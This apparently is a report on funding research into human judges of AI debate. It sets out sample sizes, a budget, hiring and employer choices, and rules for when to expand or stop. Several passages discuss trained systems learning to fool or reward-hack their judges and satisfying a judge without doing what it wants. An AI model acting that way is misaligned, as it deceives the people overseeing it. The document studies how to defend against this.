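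Another argument for spending now is that findings about people should stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. Irving and Askell write, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." People will probably fall for the same fallacies in ten years, but a judge's accuracy also depends on the debater, so a score from debates with GPT-4 is weak evidence of how accurately people would judge debates with a newer model. Records of which mistakes people make, and on which questions, should stay useful longer than these scores. A funder could require researchers to publish every transcript and verdict so that others can reuse them.

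Experiments have also become easier to run. Irving and Askell expected that expert debaters might be scarce or expensive. Language models can now serve as the debaters in thousands of sessions, though researchers would still have to train them against the judges.

The small number of studies with people is a weaker reason to pay for more. It suggests that easy discoveries remain, but researchers may have had good reasons to work on something else. In his 2024 talk, Michael said that models weren't very good at judging or debating, so researchers would probably need many humans. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the better reason to use people today is that their errors differ from a model's, so an AI judge can't stand in for them.

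### Reasons to spend the money elsewhere

A company that never asks people to judge AI has little use for a better estimate of how accurate their judgments are. Google DeepMind expects AI judges to supply most training rewards. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that its safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production", so a study that produces an accuracy figure but no usable method might have little influence there.

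But people will probably remain somewhere in the process. UK AISI expects automated filters to catch suspicious actions by AI agents, and expects a person to eventually confirm any costly response. The objection is therefore a good reason to shift spending from research on how well people rate ordinary answers to research on how well they audit AI systems.

The worry that results won't carry over to stronger systems is harder to answer. Irving and Askell called this "a hard ask" and considered the problem fundamental, since nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet. They worried mainly that a method would do well in an experiment and fail later. A funder can reduce this risk by paying to repeat the experiment with each generation of debaters, using new judges from the same population. A fall in the judges' accuracy every time the debaters improve would be a warning. Steady accuracy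 would give developers some reason for confidence, though it could still fall with the next generation.

We may already know part of the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's team hypothesises that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents this. If so, there is little point in paying to learn that a trained system can fool people who judge its answers unaided. It is worth paying to learn how much an opposing debater would protect them, because we don't know that yet.

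Another objection is that oversight methods are meant for questions without an answer key, and more of the usual experiments won't help with those. Funding could be more useful for methods that estimate errors without an answer key, such as moving an advantage from one debater to the other. But these methods give only a lower limit on the error rate, so much of the objection still holds.

Theoretical progress of the kind Irving proposes makes measurements of judges more useful, because the proposal for avoiding systematic errors depends on an estimate of how often people are wrong. Better theory would make good judges unnecessary only if it produced a protocol that works with almost any judge, and theorists don't appear to be close to finding one.

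### What a decisive study would cost

Suppose researchers train two systems to win over human judges. One is a pair of debaters, and the other is a single adviser that chooses its own answer. Each judge sees one session and gives one verdict. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of judges in each group should be roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

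Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% takes about 353 judges per group, and distinguishing 60% from 65% takes about 1,466, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Published experiments are much smaller. Carro and colleagues' main comparison had groups of 92 and 80 judges. With groups that size, researchers would miss a true difference of 60% versus 70% about 72% of the time.

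The judges themselves are cheap. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, recommends in *What is your pricing?* that participants be paid at least £9 an hour, and it charges universities and nonprofits a further third. A half-hour session therefore costs £6, and the 2,932 judges in the larger study would cost about £17,600, before any tax on the fee. Prolific's advice on pay also cites research suggesting about $16 an hour for half-hour studies, because low pay attracts a narrower range of people. At that rate the judges would cost about £23,000. The UK AI Security Institute says grants in the Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million, so even the higher figure is less than half of the smallest grant.

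#### Why more judges are not enough

The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but people who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the researchers have only 50 debates, so that about 29 of the 1,466 judges read each one. If verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of 0.2, the group's verdicts provide only as much information as about 220 independent ones. Adding more judges could never raise that number above 250. Using the same questions in both groups would help somewhat, but the researchers would still need hundreds of different questions.

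Another useful study would test whether judges' accuracy falls less in debate as training continues. It would need four groups of judges, one for each format before training and one for each format after. If accuracy is near 60% throughout, the study would need about 3,000 judges per group to detect a fall that is five percentage points smaller in debate. At £6 each, the 12,000 judges would cost about £72,000.

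The table gives a rough budget for the simpler, two-group study. The expert fees and computing costs are guesses, and training a leading model could cost many times more.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the final test | 2,932 sessions at £6 | £18,000 |
| Questions | 300 questions, with two hours of expert time each at £60 an hour | £36,000 |
| Human verdicts for training the systems | 10,000 sessions at £6 | £60,000 |
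| Computing | ten training runs, each using 64 chips for three days at £2 per chip per hour | £92,000 |
| Staff | two researchers for a year at £100,000 each | £200,000 |

The total is about £406,000, and the judges in the final test account for only 4% of it. Even if the work took six months, staff would cost more than five times as much as those judges. Recruiting fewer judges to save money makes little sense, since even the version with four groups would add only about £55,000 for judges.

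A grant of £50,000 could pay for the judges or for a pilot, but not for the whole study. A pilot would be a sensible start, and UK AISI recommends small trials to improve the design of this kind of experiment. A grant near the top of the range would cover the whole study and leave enough to repeat it with another model.

Sampura Research may not need new money to train systems against human judges. It budgets about $1 million a quarter for computing and human data, according to its job advert *Founding Member of Technical Staff*. That is more than three times the table's total for non-staff costs. Before paying another group to do this work, a funder should find out whether Sampura plans to do it. If it doesn't, there is a clear gap to fill.

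### What kind of researcher to hire

Irving and Askell wanted people who could design rigorous experiments on how others think and behave, and who would work closely with machine learning researchers. They didn't need a background in machine learning, because people would play the part of the AI systems in the experiments.

The forum post on careers for social scientists argues that many readers have misread the paper's title as a call for social scientists of every kind and level. The author thinks the openings were for a few researchers with roughly doctoral training in quantitative cognitive science or neuroscience who could also program. An applicant for such a job at DeepMind told the author that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research with people.

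The post is probably right about the jobs. But readers had some reason for the broader interpretation, since Irving and Askell said that economics, political science, social psychology and law were all relevant. The skills required have also changed, because training language models to debate takes machine learning, which an experiment with human debaters didn't.

For the study in the table, the best team would probably pair an experimental psychologist or cognitive scientist with a machine learning engineer. The psychologist or cognitive scientist would choose the judges, check that the false answers are plausible, assign people to groups at random and plan an analysis that accounts for several verdicts coming from the same debate. Hiring two engineers would risk more results like those of Rahman and colleagues, which are hard to interpret because their study didn't assign judges to formats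 at random.

Bridgers (2024, *Scalable Oversight*), for example, moved from cognitive science to Google DeepMind's alignment team. Bridgers had studied how people learn to exploit loopholes, like a child who clears the floor by piling all the toys on the bed. That is good preparation for studying systems that learn to satisfy a judge without doing what the judge wants.

Many psychologists might not want the job. One person who fitted the description wrote in the forum post that running experiments to imitate AI training sounded "not fun", because it isn't mainly about understanding people. Funders should therefore look for candidates who care about the engineering problem, and shouldn't assume that every unemployed cognitive scientist would want the work.

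### Where the researcher should work

Employers differ in what they let a researcher test and say. The table describes what to expect in general, but the terms of a particular contract matter more.

| | Access to models | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | can train the company's best models and see unreleased ones | low | the company can refuse or delay |
| University with a grant | can train open models and pay to use commercial ones | high, if the funder doesn't interfere | high |
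| Independent institute | much the same as a university, or better if companies cooperate | high, if the institute doesn't depend on company money | high, except for confidential material |
| Short collaboration | depends on the partner and ends with the project | mixed | depends on what the partners agree beforehand |

AI companies are attractive employers. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in philosophy, political science or economics. Hashim suggests that access may be more tempting than money, and compares moving from academia to an AI company to the revolving door between regulators and industry, which can change people's incentives without their noticing. A company researcher who finds that human judges are easy to fool would be reporting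 a problem with their employer's product.

A grant can provide some of the access without the job. The Alignment Project can offer its researchers cloud computing, API credits to pay for the use of commercial models, and regular advice from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so university researchers with a grant may still depend on company money.

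According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, refuses cash from leading developers and their executives but accepts API credits from several of them. The same policy would suit independent institutes that study human judges. Credits still create some dependence, because a company could withdraw them, but nobody's salary would depend on a favourable result.

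Short collaborations work well for pilots but are less suitable for the full study, because the researchers need time to write questions, train the debaters and start again if the debaters lie unconvincingly.

A university or independent institute that trains open models is probably best placed to run the decisive study, with an agreement that lets it repeat the test at an AI company. The agreement should guarantee the right to publish any result. Working inside a company may be the only practical way to study how people audit its confidential systems.

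### What funders and experts say

Public statements support work on oversight in general. The UK government's press release on the Challenge Fund calls human oversight one of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* reports that more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities, and focused more on oversight than on building new models.

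*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to rank 105 research areas by asking 53 experts to each rate part of the list for importance and tractability. Its summary highlights early warning and monitoring of risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, and better oversight of AI agents. Every area involving several AI agents ranked in the top 30. Since each expert rated only part of the list, small differences in rank mean little.

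Research on human judges could fit these priorities but isn't specifically among them. For example, a project to improve oversight of agents might use only AI monitors. The survey gives more support to experiments on auditing agents than to another study of reading comprehension.

The main private funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has plenty of money. It expected to give more than $500 million in 2025 for work on AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks, according to its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. The study in the table would cost about 0.1% of that. The funder said a shortage of senior staff was increasingly holding back its work. It also seems willing to pay for larger projects on oversight. Jake Mendel, who works on its AI safety grants, told Bloomberg that Jain had first asked for a small grant and that Mendel's team encouraged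 him to propose something more ambitious.

This and the forum post's account of too few jobs for qualified people can both be true. A funder may be short of experienced people who can start and lead a team, while researchers who would join one have nowhere to apply. In that case, paying someone to lead a group would do more good than offering many small grants.

Few current job adverts ask for the kind of experimentalist described in 2019. Sampura planned to hire about two people to start in late September 2026 and two more in January 2027, at salaries from £100,000 to £290,000. It asks for a degree in computer science, mathematics or a related field, or equivalent experience, and lists human-computer interaction among several useful specialities. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the job with a deadline of 30 September, and most of the research jobs listed beside it were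 in machine learning. The recruitment company Prolific says in its 2026 advert, *Research Scientist*, that it is expanding its research team. A post there would suit an experimentalist but would not be in AI safety.

### When to expand, hold or stop

A funder should decide how to respond to each result before the study begins, while nobody yet has a finding to defend. Reasonable rules would be:

- **Expand** if people judge clearly better with trained debaters than with a trained adviser on at least two kinds of question, including one where they have all the information but lack the expertise. The next grants should pay for harder subjects and stronger debaters. A failure could also justify more work if the mistakes fall into recognisable groups, because developers could then write rules to prevent them.
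- **Hold** if the benefit appears on only one kind of question or disappears with a better model. It would still be worth repeating the experiment with new models, but not hiring a larger team.
- **Stop** funding debate with human judges if they do no better than guessing after training, under several sets of rules and with carefully chosen judges. The money should then go to methods that depend less on human verdicts.

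Work on human auditing needs its own stopping rule, because people who are poor judges overall can still catch errors that an AI judge misses. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, they did so on 12.7% of items. If that share fell close to zero with newer models, even with experts checking, there would be little reason to keep paying for human checks. Bloomberg reports that Sampura's founders accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI.

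Funders shouldn't stop because of one result that isn't statistically significant. A study with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of the size it was designed to detect. The confidence interval is more informative. If it runs from −1 to +2 percentage points, debate probably doesn't help enough to matter. If it is as wide as the one for final accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the study had too few judges.
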